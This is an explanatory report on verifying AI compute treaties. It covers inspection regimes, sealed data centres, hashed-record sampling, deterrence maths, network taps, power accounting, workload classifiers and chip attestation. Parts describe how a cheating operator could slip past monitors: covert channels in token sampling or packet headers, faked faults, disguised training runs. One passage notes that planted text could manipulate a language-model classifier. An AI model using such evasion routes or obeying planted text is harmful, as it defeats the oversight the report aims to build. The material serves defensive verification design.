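Getting both sides to trust the box is difficult. The host worries that it secretly stores the measurements, and the inspector worries that a hidden switch makes it give a positive result. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), writes that nuclear specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and have failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips.

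In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to keep the secret out of the electronics. The inspector fires neutrons through the warhead at a set of detectors that count how many get through. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons reach one detector and 550 reach another. Before the test, the host secretly loads the first detector with a count of 700 and the second with 450. With a genuine warhead, these and all the other detectors finish at 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. A fake that let 400 neutrons through to the first detector would bring that detector's total to 1,100 instead.

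A dishonest host might load the detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which to use on the suspect object and which on a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A host with a fake has to guess which set will be used on it, so its chance of escaping detection is one in two after one round and about one in a thousand after ten. The test depends on the reference warhead being genuine, which has to be established separately. A laboratory demonstration in 2016 used metal cubes instead of warheads.

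The sealed computers proposed for AI use the same idea, but their task is much harder than that of CIVET or TRIS because they may have to run an entire AI model.

### Who would do the inspecting

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also looked at who carries out inspections, using a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral treaties, states inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. International institutions supplied the inspectors in 47.4 per cent of the multilateral cases and 4.9 per cent of the bilateral ones. In a set of 99 mechanisms, 4.9 per cent can be four cases at most, so the tenfold difference is less reliable than it appears. The direction is unsurprising, because a hundred states cannot manage mutual visits as two can.

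Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The IAEA uses cameras and seals, and the organisation preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban has a worldwide network of 337 facilities. By contrast, all ten clauses that forbid interference with satellites and other national means of monitoring come from bilateral treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment.

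From this, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation for a multilateral AI treaty, with three layers:

- Continuous remote monitoring would use data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services, along with information that companies volunteer.
- Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and others after an anomaly or a request from a member state.
- Certain anomalies in computing activity would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government had to make the accusation.

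The third layer is a sensible response to the disuse of challenge inspections, but it depends on the quality of the first layer. Power and trade data give only rough estimates of computing capacity, so a trigger sensitive enough to catch a cluster of 10,000 chips would also send inspectors to many innocent sites. Governments would presumably argue over the threshold instead of the accusation. The proposal also assumes a treaty with many members. If the first agreement is between the United States and China alone, they would probably inspect each other, judging by the same data.

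Recruiting inspectors would be harder than in earlier regimes. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of senior engineers at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 100 inspectors $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, which is small compared with the price of the hardware they would check. Salary scales at international organisations may be a bigger obstacle than the total cost. The OPCW also limits inspectors to seven years of service, so it regularly loses its most experienced people.

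Inspection rules for AI would also become outdated quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 inspection procedures still largely work because chemical weapons have barely changed, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Daley points out that scientists from many countries spent two decades testing methods that later went into the nuclear test ban's verification system, and that AI negotiators will not have that long. Daley suggests short cycles of joint testing that could start before any treaty exists.

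### Inspecting a data centre

Cankaya's working draft sketches what inspectors would do at a data centre if the United States and China were checking each other. Nobody has built the whole system. The draft assumes that each side has hackers as good as any in the world and that neither trusts the other's chips. The verifier installs recording devices on the network, and the physical inspection is largely meant to ensure that nobody bypasses or alters these devices.

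| Treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Watched continuously | People entering and leaving, and the devices they touch; unusual radio or sound emissions; the cabling of the verifier's instruments; the outer perimeter |
| Checked at random | Optical parts that split or direct data; whether the sensors work as specified; who made each device; any seals |
| Never trusted, even after inspection | Chips that the side relying on them did not make and assemble at home; software that this side neither wrote nor can prove correct mathematically |

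The last row rules out opening a server to check its chips for tampering. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by slightly changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. This leaves the circuit's layout unchanged, and even an electron microscope is very unlikely to reveal it. An optical splitter, by contrast, is just fused glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Cankaya therefore has inspectors check the simple parts that control where data can go, and handles the complex parts by having each side's computers check the other's results.

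The host needs protection from the inspectors as well. Cankaya suggests that the host could insist on inspection teams of mixed backgrounds whose members watch one another, since a rival might bribe or recruit an inspector. The sensors that detect stray signals would send the verifier only an alarm. An alarm would not prove cheating, because equipment also breaks, so the two sides would need to agree in advance how to investigate alarms.

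Cankaya would like the whole monitoring system to cost less than 10 per cent of what the hardware it monitors costs, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Part of that cost is sealing the site so that data cannot leave except through monitored cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that the materials for this would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for a group of eight racks. They include metal enclosures, filters on power lines, and equipment that detects or drowns out hidden signals. At $4 million a rack, that is about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the value of the hardware.

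The estimate is low partly because MIRI accepts a leak of a few kilobits a second instead of trying to block every signal. At 5 kilobits a second, smuggling out a fairly small model of 70 billion weights would take more than three years. The figures come from a three-week study and assume mass production, and the price of the power filters is particularly uncertain. MIRI expects governments would want to build a prototype and attack it before relying on the design.

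MIRI describes several levels of inspection. The lightest is to test an enclosure from the outside for leaks, which inspectors could do for most of a site. Opening a server takes it out of service for a while but can expose undeclared parts, such as an extra hard drive. X-rays can show where a component differs from a known good one. The most thorough method is to take the hardware to a laboratory and examine it in a way that destroys it.

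For a site with 800 racks, worth $3.2 billion, the sealing materials would cost between $3.5 million and $15 million. Tearing down ten racks would destroy up to $40 million of equipment each time. If the owner had tampered with one rack in ten, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them about 65 per cent of the time. If they had tampered with only one in a hundred, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. MIRI suggests that inspectors could get more for their money by destroying cheaper components where someone could most easily hide something, but is not sure that even full teardowns would give inspectors an advantage over the owner.

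## Hashed records and random sampling

Inspectors can tear down only a few racks to look for tampering, but a verifier can run thousands of checks on records of what the racks computed, because these checks destroy nothing. Most proposals for light verification depend on this difference. The prover records everything its machines do and hands over only hashes, and the verifier later has a tiny random share of the records examined.

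### One cycle of recording and checking

Cankaya describes how this could work in a data centre that answers users' requests:

1. A request comes in over a cable, and the answer goes out the same way. A device on the cable hashes the traffic as it passes, without working out where one request ends and the next begins.
2. The hashes go to the verifier. The prover gets an identical copy and recalculates them, to make sure that the device has sent nothing else.
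3. The prover keeps the original data and writes a manifest, an index of which hashes belong to which piece of work.
4. Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random.
5. The prover feeds the matching data into sealed computers on its own premises. These confirm that the data produce the hashes, rerun the computation and check the result against the rules.
6. If all is well, the verifier learns only that the chosen hashes passed.

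A prover that cannot produce matching data fails the check outright. The two sides have to investigate if the rerun gives a different output or if their sealed computers give different results.

The prover has to hand over the hashes before anyone picks the sample. Otherwise it could prepare honest records for the chosen items and invent the rest. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) proposes drawing the sample with a public random beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at set times. The first number published after the hashes arrive determines which records to check. This also protects the prover, because the verifier cannot target a particular customer's records.

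Hashing a record makes later changes detectable, but the record may have been false from the start. Xia and colleagues tested a prototype for catching false records, meant for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model (train an existing model further). They fine-tuned a model of 7 billion weights for 100 steps and planted three violations. They then drew ten steps at random to check, using a simpler source of random numbers than a beacon. The first seven passed, but step 35 failed because the weights were recorded as unchanged and a rerun showed that they had changed. Separate, targeted tests caught the other two violations. The audit took 145 seconds and the training 363, so sampling saves much less time on a run this short than it would on a long one.

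Hashing and saving the records added less than 1 per cent to the time per step. Making the training exactly repeatable, which the reruns need, slowed it by 13 to 50 per cent for the same size of model. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that a year of outgoing traffic from a service with 100,000 accelerators would fill 1,260 petabytes. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, under 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre, and the estimate is deliberately pessimistic. A prover may mind the security risk more than the price, since it would have to keep a year of users' conversations that it might otherwise have deleted.

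The two sides also have to agree how much data goes into each hash. If a hash covers a single token (a word or part of a word) in a standard wrapper, the verifier can hash all 200,000 tokens in a typical vocabulary and see which one matches. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by hashing at least ten tokens, or 100 network packets, together. Xia and colleagues add a secret random number to each record before hashing it. If a single hash covered a whole month, the data behind it would also be impossible to guess, but checking it would mean rerunning a month of work.

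### How many checks are enough

Suppose that a share p of the records breaks the rules, and that a check always recognises a bad record. A record picked at random is good with probability 1 − p. If the verifier picks n records independently, all of them are good with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one bad record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1 per cent of records are bad, a verifier who checks 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one. If 0.1 per cent are bad, the verifier needs 3,000 checks for the same chance.

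A simple rule estimates how much cheating a clean result rules out. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so after n clean checks the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3/n of the records are bad. For 10,000 checks, that is 0.03 per cent.

The formula does not include the total number of records, so 3,000 checks give the same assurance about 200,000 accelerators as about 1,000, just as a poll of 3,000 voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. The burden of verification relative to the data centre's size falls as the data centre grows.

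The formula assumes that there are many more records than checks. Xia and colleagues give exact figures for a training run of 200 steps with ten checks. The chance of picking at least one bad step is 5 per cent if there is one, 23 per cent if there are five and 41 per cent if there are ten. If only one step is bad, the verifier must check 180 of the 200 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives a more favourable example, in which a cheat alters 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation and checking ten finds at least one altered block about 65 per cent of the time.

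Concentrating checks on unusual records can shorten an audit when the violation makes records look unusual. Xia and colleagues sent about four-fifths of their checks to the 15 per cent of steps with the most unusual records. When the planted violation was a quadrupled learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights larger, this cut the audit time by 49 per cent in one test and 67 per cent in another. When the violation was five skipped updates, none of them looked unusual, and the audit took 38 per cent longer than pure random sampling for the same chance of catching one. Xia and colleagues also set the number of checks using their knowledge of the planted violations, which a real verifier would not have. A prover who writes the records can make them look ordinary, so most of the protection against a capable cheat probably has to come from purely random checks.

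### A small share of a large workload

A limit of 0.03 per cent sounds strict, but it can cover a great many requests. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 accelerators that answers N = 17 billion requests a day. With n = 10,800 checks a day, the sampling rate is

q = n / N = 10,800 / 17 billion, or about 1 in 1.6 million.

On average, the sample includes about one in every 1/q, or 1.6 million, bad requests. If there are b bad requests in a day, the chance of catching at least one is roughly 1 − e^(−qb).

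| Bad requests in a day | Share of all requests | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00006% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.0006% | 6% |
| 1 million | 0.006% | 47% |
| 4.7 million | 0.028% | 95% |

Whether this is good enough depends on the rule. If the rule is a cap on training, 0.028 per cent of the fleet, the equivalent of 56 accelerators, would need 14 years to reach 10^25 operations, assuming each accelerator has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of capacity. If the rule forbids using a model to plan cyberattacks, 10,000 requests could do serious harm, and the verifier would almost certainly miss them. Cankaya wants the system to detect forbidden uses of permitted models, but these sampling rates are far too low to detect small-scale misuse.

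The comparison with 56 accelerators also depends on what the verifier samples. If it samples requests, a training job that occupies 1,000 accelerators all day might count as one record among 17 billion. If it sampled random moments of accelerator time, each job's chance of selection would be proportional to its size.

For the same effort, sampling smaller units is usually more likely to catch a bad request. Checking ten groups of 1,000 requests takes about as much work as checking 10,000 single requests. If 0.1 per cent of requests are bad and they all came in one burst, they fill 0.1 per cent of the groups. Ten groups would then include a bad one only 1 per cent of the time, while 10,000 single requests would almost certainly include one. However, a single request may look harmless when the customer's whole session would not, so a verifier looking for misuse might still sample whole sessions,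 despite the lower chance of including a bad one.

### What deters a cheat

Even a modest chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating if the prover has a lot to lose. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) formalized this idea. Cryptographers had mostly designed for opponents who follow the procedure but try to learn more than they should, or for opponents who will do anything. Protection against the second kind was usually too slow to use. A covert adversary falls between the two, since it is willing to cheat but not if it is likely to be caught. Aumann and Lindell thought this described many people in business, politics and diplomacy.

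Their guarantee uses a deterrence factor, ε. If a way of cheating succeeds with probability p, the other side catches it with probability at least ε × p. A cheater can still succeed, and may learn secrets or change the result. In exchange, the protection takes much less computation. With ε at one half, their general method for two parties was only a fixed multiple slower than a method that assumed everyone would follow the procedure.

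Xia and colleagues work out how large the penalty must be. Let P be the chance of detection, G the gain from undetected cheating and L the loss on detection. Cheating does not pay on average when

P × L > (1 − P) × G, or L / G > (1 − P) / P.

With a 5 per cent chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 19 times the gain. With a 23 per cent chance, it must exceed 3.4 times the gain, and with a 95 per cent chance, about one-twentieth of the gain.

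This calculation assumes that a cheat gains nothing if the verifier catches it. That may be true of a contractor who does not get paid, but a state that has trained a forbidden model can keep it. Aumann and Lindell compare such cases to letting a bank robber keep the money. The condition then becomes P × L > G, so even with a 95 per cent chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed the whole gain. Early detection therefore matters a great deal, because it can stop the prover before it finishes the model.

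Repeated checks make a long violation more likely to be detected. If each day of a violation has an independent 5 per cent chance of detection, the cumulative chance reaches 79 per cent after 30 days. A long training run is therefore easier to deter than a single forbidden request.

The penalty also has to be credible. *Calling Out Cheaters* points out that in the basic covert model, a party that detects cheating cannot prove it to anyone else. The paper extends the model to give the victim a certificate that it can publish without revealing its own secrets and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. It argues that fear of public exposure would then make even a small ε enough to deter cheating. For AI, a certificate might work well when data do not match a signed hash, since anyone given the data can repeat the comparison. Proving to outsiders that a rerun had failed would be harder,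 because they would need to see the model or trust the sealed computers.

### Telling faults from cheating

Checks can fail even when the prover has not cheated, a possibility the discussion so far has ignored. A stray particle can flip a bit in memory, a disk can fail, or the checking software can misjudge an unusual case. Cankaya calls the difficulty of distinguishing such faults from cheating the attribution problem. A prover that can blame every failed check on a fault has less reason to fear detection, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation.

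Suppose checks wrongly fail 0.1 per cent of the time. At 10,800 checks a day, the verifier gets about 11 false alarms every day. If 0.028 per cent of requests are bad, it also gets about three genuine alarms. Doubling the number of checks would double both. The error rate would have to be about 1 in 4 million for the verifier to get only one false alarm a year at 10,800 checks a day.

Nobody has shown an error rate anywhere near that low. Xia and colleagues reran 2,100 training steps, and every one matched exactly. By the 3/n rule, this result is still compatible with an error rate of 0.14 per cent, which would mean 15 false alarms a day.

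Continuous monitors can produce many more false alarms. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested one that measures the electric current of a single accelerator to detect undeclared work. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitors on 200,000 accelerators would raise about 540,000 false alarms a day. The rate is very uncertain because it is based on one alarm, but even a rate a thousand times lower would produce about 540 a day. Kimpson suggests treating an alarm as the IAEA treats an "anomaly", which starts an inquiry but does not establish a violation.

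The inquiry that Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on would reveal more at each stage and always end in a finding of either error or malice, but the draft does not specify the stages. Baker and colleagues suggest several responses to ambiguous findings, including more sampling in the suspicious area, a commission to settle disputes, more intrusive checks and a costly pause. A procedure built from these ideas might run as follows:

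1. Rerun the same record on other hardware. A chance fault in the checking equipment should disappear, and the verifier learns no more about the data.
2. Draw more records from the same machines or the same hour. After 300 clean checks, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of that batch is bad.
3. If failures continue, have the sealed computers release agreed details, starting with the hashes of the suspicious data.
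4. Refer the case to a joint commission, which can send inspectors to the hardware or ask the prover to pause it.

Most false alarms should end at the first two stages, which disclose almost nothing. The pattern of failures can also help distinguish faults from cheating, because random faults should be spread across machines and customers, while a cheat's missing records will tend to cluster around whatever the cheat is hiding.

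A careful cheat would imitate ordinary faults. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Meta's training of Llama 3 that a cluster of 200,000 accelerators has about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day, so a few invented ones would not stand out. They suggest screening the records for suspicious failure rates. Even a small allowance for lost data would be risky, because a prover allowed to lose one record in 10,000 could hide 1.7 million requests a day in the example fleet. Under Cankaya and colleagues' stricter rule, missing data always fail the check, which would give the prover a strong reason to keep backups.

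The verifier could also abuse faults by making its own equipment fail on purpose, since each failure could pass one bit of secret information to the outside. Cankaya therefore proposes an agreed limit on faults, beyond which the prover has grounds for suspicion.

### Work that nobody recorded

The verifier can only sample from the hashes it receives. If the prover runs a tenth of its accelerators without recording their work, all 3,000 checks can still pass every day. Cankaya and colleagues put their recorder on the cables between the data centre and the outside world, so a secret training run inside could also go unrecorded until someone tried to send out the result.

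Comparing a computation with its record also does not achieve subgoal 1B, because the prover may record a violation accurately. In simulations by Xia and colleagues, harmful training data passed the check every time if the prover had committed to it from the start.

Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for unrecorded work by accounting for the chips' computing power. The verifier adds up all the work it has confirmed and subtracts this from what the chips could have done in the same time. If too little is left over for a forbidden training run, the prover cannot have carried one out on those chips. This calculation is hard to get right because chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. An honest prover might report a run as 10^25 operations when it took 1.5 × 10^25, which would leave a third of the chips' work unexplained. A dishonest prover could claim that repeated operations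 explain the work done in a hidden run.

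## Network taps, power sensors and security features in chips

Random sampling cannot catch work missing from the records. A verifier can catch some of this work with instruments that record activity whether or not the prover declares it. These can go on the network cables, around the machines (on the power supply, for example) or inside the accelerators. Baker and colleagues count each of the three as a separate layer of verification.

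| Where the instrument goes | What it records | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network cables | Hashes or samples of the traffic | Works with existing accelerators and can identify single computations | The traffic between accelerators is too heavy to record in full |
| Power supply and surroundings | Electricity use, heat and similar signals | Works with existing accelerators and copies no data | Shows roughly how much work the chips did, but not exactly which work |
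| Inside the accelerator | The software, code and data that the chip loads | Could give the most detailed evidence | Both sides must trust the chip, and older chips may need replacing |

Baker and colleagues think security features in chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Network taps and power sensors look more practical for accelerators that companies have already installed.

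### A packet's path through the Secure Gateway Device

A device that hashes a data centre's traffic has to satisfy two parties who suspect each other. The verifier fears that the prover will slip data past it, and the prover fears that it will leak secrets to the verifier. Cankaya and colleagues designed the Secure Gateway Device to deal with both problems. It sits on the frontend, just inside the gateway that decrypts traffic from the internet. Data travel in packets, each with a header, which holds addresses and settings, and a payload, which holds the content. An outgoing packet passes through the device like this:

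1. Before the packet arrives, each side's own computer generates a random number and hands over a commitment to it. Both sides then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them into one that neither side could have chosen.
2. The device overwrites every part of the header that the sender could have chosen freely, using these shared random numbers or fixed values.
3. It holds the packet for a moment and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between packets cannot carry a message.
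4. A processor hashes the payloads of a group of packets and sends the hash to the verifier down a separate optical fibre.
5. A splitter on that fibre gives the prover its own copy of the hash to check.

Headers can carry hidden messages. Whoever opens a connection can choose its port number, which computers use to keep connections apart. Choosing between two port numbers sends one hidden bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. To prevent this, the device replaces the port number with a random one and keeps a table of the originals so replies still reach the right place.

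Both sides have to trust only the splitters and other simple optical components, which they can inspect, so they don't need a chip that they both trust. The verifier supplies the hashing processor, and the prover can treat it as hostile because each payload has only one correct hash and any extra data would appear in the prover's copy. A hostile processor could still hide a message in the timing or exact wavelength of its light, so the prover passes the hashes through its own relay, which converts the light to an electrical signal and then back to new light on a new schedule. Since a dishonest prover could use the relay to change the hashes, another splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the verifier's processor for comparison.

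Cankaya and colleagues test the design on paper against a demanding case: 100,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, with every token in its own 200-byte wrapper. The outgoing traffic is then

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 gigabytes, or 320 gigabits, a second.

A programmable chip that costs about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second with 13 per cent of its circuits. The verifier would have to store 200 petabytes of hashes a year if each packet were hashed separately, but only 2 petabytes if packets were hashed in groups of a hundred. Holding packets back adds a delay of 10 to 100 milliseconds, compared with the roughly 30 milliseconds it takes to generate a single token. Because every packet waits about the same time, a user would see an answer start slightly later but then appear at normal speed.

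Cankaya and colleagues have not built a demonstration device, but they expect one to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, about 8,000 times too slow for the example above. The separate components are more developed. Other researchers have cleaned headers at 100 gigabits a second on a programmable switch, although their design assumed that a single party owned and trusted it. According to Cankaya, the German stock exchange uses 60 commercial taps to record and timestamp its traffic.

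The biggest remaining leak is in the model's answers. A language model picks each token partly at random, and a rerun may not match the original exactly, so a cheat could hide about 0.1 bits of data per token. In the worst case, with the cluster running at full capacity and the cheat controlling every answer, 200,000 accelerators could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. That is 8,000 times the 5 kilobits a second used earlier to illustrate the physical leaks that MIRI would tolerate. Reruns that match exactly would close most of that gap. By comparison, a cheat who faked hardware failures to send messages could get out only about one kilobit a day.

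The device also does not stop hidden messages in incoming traffic, since users can type whatever they like. A prover could therefore send instructions for secret work into the cluster without the verifier noticing.

### Why the backend is harder to tap

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) compares the frontend and backend networks of a standard unit of 256 Nvidia accelerators. When the unit serves users, it sends out about 385,000 tokens a second over the frontend. At 250 bytes each, that is 0.77 gigabits a second, which a cheap network card could handle. The unit's backend links to other units can carry 204,800 gigabits a second, about 266,000 times as much.

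A data centre with 200,000 accelerators would have about 600 gigabits a second of frontend traffic. Cankaya allows for 100 times more, because nobody outside the companies seems to know what other traffic enters or leaves a real AI data centre. About 150 programmable chips and 300 optical transceivers would be enough even for that larger volume. They would cost $885,000, or about 0.01 per cent of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Colossus 1. Reliability may matter more to the prover than price, because a broken tap would cut off the unit behind it, and Cankaya estimates that one unit can earn $100,000 a day.

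A tap on the backend has to be passive. It cannot hold packets back to clean them, because accelerators working on the same model constantly wait for each other's results. Instead, a splitter diverts perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of the light and lets the rest continue. Many links have little light to spare. Measurements from Meta's data centres show that some already receive much weaker signals than others, and Cankaya expects diverting 10 per cent to noticeably increase failures across a large fleet. Some short links use a cheaper kind of fibre with even less margin, and the prover might have to replace the transceivers on those links.

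Copper cables are even harder to tap, since no simple splitter exists for them. Nvidia's NVL72 system connects 72 accelerators by copper inside one rack, and larger copper systems are coming. To copy that traffic, the verifier would need the maker of the switches or signal boosters to modify its product, which Cankaya expects to take at least a year. Google's TPU pods pose a similar problem. A pod can contain more than 9,000 chips, so a company could complete a frontier training run inside one pod without any data crossing a tap between pods.

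Recording all backend traffic would take an impossible amount of storage, so Cankaya proposes random sampling. The verifier puts a splitter on each of the 256 fibres that link a unit to the others, and an optical switch connects one randomly chosen fibre at a time to a recorder, so the prover cannot predict which fibre will be recorded. Recording 0.01 per cent of the traffic produces about 20 gigabits a second, which one programmable chip can process. A short recording is still informative because the long lists of numbers that accelerators exchange are practically unique to one computation. The equipment would cost about $25,000 per unit, or 0.2 per cent of the unit's price. Tapping deeper inside the unit could raise this to 1.5 per cent. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* presents taps as related to, but more involved than, limiting the bandwidth of these links.

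Traffic to and from storage falls between the two extremes. It shows which models and data sets the accelerators load and when they save a partly trained model. Cankaya thinks the verifier could hash all of this traffic for between 0.3 and 0.75 per cent of the data centre's cost. Cankaya would tap it second, after the frontend.

Cankaya's target for the whole retrofit is under 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware, and ideally under 1 per cent. Nobody has shown that a complete system can meet either figure. The estimates above for the frontend, storage and backend add up to roughly 0.5 to 2.3 per cent, not including the cost of guards, sealing the site or computers for reruns. The 10 per cent ceiling therefore looks achievable, but a verifier who insists on deep backend taps would probably miss the 1 per cent goal.

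### Making the electricity add up

The reading on a power meter sets an upper limit on how much computing the prover could have done. If the chips use E joules of energy and can perform at most η operations per joule, then

work done ≤ E × η.

The accelerators in the earlier electricity example, at 10^15 operations a second and 1.4 kilowatts each, perform about 7 × 10^11 operations per joule. If 10,000 of them run all day, the meter records 336 megawatt-hours, or 1.2 × 10^12 joules, so they can have performed at most 8.6 × 10^23 operations.

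The verifier can use this maximum as the total in compute accounting, which Scher and Thiergart suggest for finding unrecorded work by subtracting confirmed work from the total. Suppose that reruns confirm declared work of 3.5 × 10^23 operations, or 40 per cent of the maximum, leaving 5.2 × 10^23 operations unexplained. If a developer hid that much work every day, it would reach a cap of 10^25 operations in 19 days, so the check is nearly useless in this form.

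The gap is large because chips in honest use rarely reach their top speed. They spend much of their time waiting for data and use electricity while they wait. The verifier therefore has to work out the best speed anyone could achieve on the declared work. If that is 45 per cent of the maximum, only 5 per cent remains unexplained, and a hidden run would need about 230 days to reach the cap.

The result depends heavily on that 45 per cent. Baker and colleagues list this kind of modelling as an unsolved research problem. Given a job and a description of the cluster, the verifier needs to predict both the best possible speed and the physical signals the job should produce. A low estimate benefits the prover, because it makes slow declared work look normal. The number format also matters, because many accelerators can perform more operations per joule with less precise numbers.

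A measurement error can also hide more computing at a larger site. In a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, an error of 2 per cent could hide the work of 2,000 of them. Running at 40 per cent of capacity, those 2,000 would pass 10^25 operations in about 145 days. Power accounting is therefore better suited to ruling out a very large secret run than to enforcing a low cap. It also has some cost for the prover, because someone has to supply trusted computers to confirm the declared work.

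### Recognising training from physical signals

More frequent readings may also show what kind of work a chip is doing. In training, the computer runs the model forwards to get an output and then works backwards to calculate how to adjust each weight. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training needs roughly three times as much energy per token as inference. Someone hiding a training run can spread that energy use over a longer period but cannot avoid it while still updating the weights.

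Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested how well a program could use such differences. They took nine readings every second from Nvidia accelerators, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine models of accelerator, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the rest included scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They disguised 421 of the training runs as other work.

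They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts readings into categories, to detect whether an accelerator was training a model. They improved the disguises and the classifier in turn over five rounds.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Whole collection, classifying runs held back from its training | 98.2% correct |
| A model of accelerator that was new to the classifier | More than 99% correct |
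| Training spread over several accelerators, with a new kind of disguise | At least 99.6% detected |
| Training on one accelerator, with a new kind of disguise | 59–100% detected, depending on the disguise |
| Disguises built with knowledge of the classifier's inner workings | 43–87% detected |

An early version trained only on honest work missed some disguises completely, so the later results depend heavily on training against an opponent. The strong result for several accelerators is the most relevant to treaties, because nobody trains a frontier model on one chip. But the largest test used only eight accelerators, and the average run lasted under three minutes. A real violation might involve thousands of accelerators for months, which would give the classifier far more evidence but also give a cheater more ways to arrange the work.

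The classifier also mistook about 3 per cent of other work for training. In a fleet of 200,000 accelerators that only served users, it might flag 6,000 at any moment. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the operator can adjust the threshold, so a regulator might accept more false alarms than a cloud company would. A regulator could also act only on alarms that persist, since training a large model takes a long time.

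Collecting the readings does not measurably slow the accelerator. Rahman and Tajdari contrast this with WAVE, another system for identifying workloads, which reads more detailed counters and makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long. Their method reads no weights, prompts or training data, but physical signals can still reveal information about a model. They cite work from 2022 in which researchers inferred the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around an accelerator's power cable. A cautious prover would want to keep the raw readings on its premises and send the verifier only the verdict.

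Hausenloy and Li have tried using a language model instead of an ordinary classifier. In their demonstration, as Cankaya describes it, a version of Claude read records of power, utilisation, memory, clock speed and temperature. It classified the work as training or inference, estimated the size of the model being trained or run, gave its confidence, and listed the signals behind its answer. Investigators can check those reasons, whereas a classifier that gives only a probability is harder to check. But a cheat might plant text that manipulates the language model, and Cankaya regards resistance to this as an open question.

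All these methods fail if the prover can forge the readings. Forgery is less of a concern when a cloud company monitors its customers, because the company controls the machines. When the prover owns the machines, Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only under three conditions they set out: the hardware must protect the readings from alteration, sign them before they travel to the verifier, and prevent anyone from replacing the monitoring program.

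Independent sensors offer another way to check. Rahman and Tajdari compared the reported power for 49 workloads on a desktop computer with readings from a household smart plug. Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes a follow-up project that would classify workloads with physical sensors, because someone could exploit weaknesses in Nvidia's software and the operating system to insert false readings. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) instead look for timing and memory measurements that remain useful when the verifier trusts neither the accelerator nor the computer that controls it.

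### Evidence from inside the chip

Some accelerators already have security features that could protect such readings. Secure boot controls which software a chip starts with. The chip contains a fixed key from its maker, uses it to check the signature on the first piece of software, and will not start if the signature is wrong. Each piece of software then checks the next one in the same way.

Attestation lets an outsider check what software a chip has loaded. As in a location check, the verifier sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs along with a hash of the loaded software. The signed number shows that the answer is new, and the verifier compares the hash with those of approved software. A certificate from the chip's maker shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.

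A trusted execution environment, on which confidential computing relies, is an isolated part of a processor whose memory the hardware encrypts, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change what runs there. A verifier could approve software that logs every model, program and data set the chip loads, then use attestation to confirm that the chip is running it. Baker and colleagues note that even trustworthy system software still has the problem of determining what a job does when the prover may have obscured its code.

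Nvidia already offers attestation commercially through Fleet Intelligence, which also checks where accelerators are. A small program on each server sends readings to Nvidia's service, which compares the accelerator's signed measurements with reference values. This helps a company find out whether someone has tampered with its machines. Between rival states, however, it would give Nvidia great power, because anyone with its signing keys could certify a false chip or approve hidden software. China would have to assume that the US government could obtain those keys, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese manufacturer.

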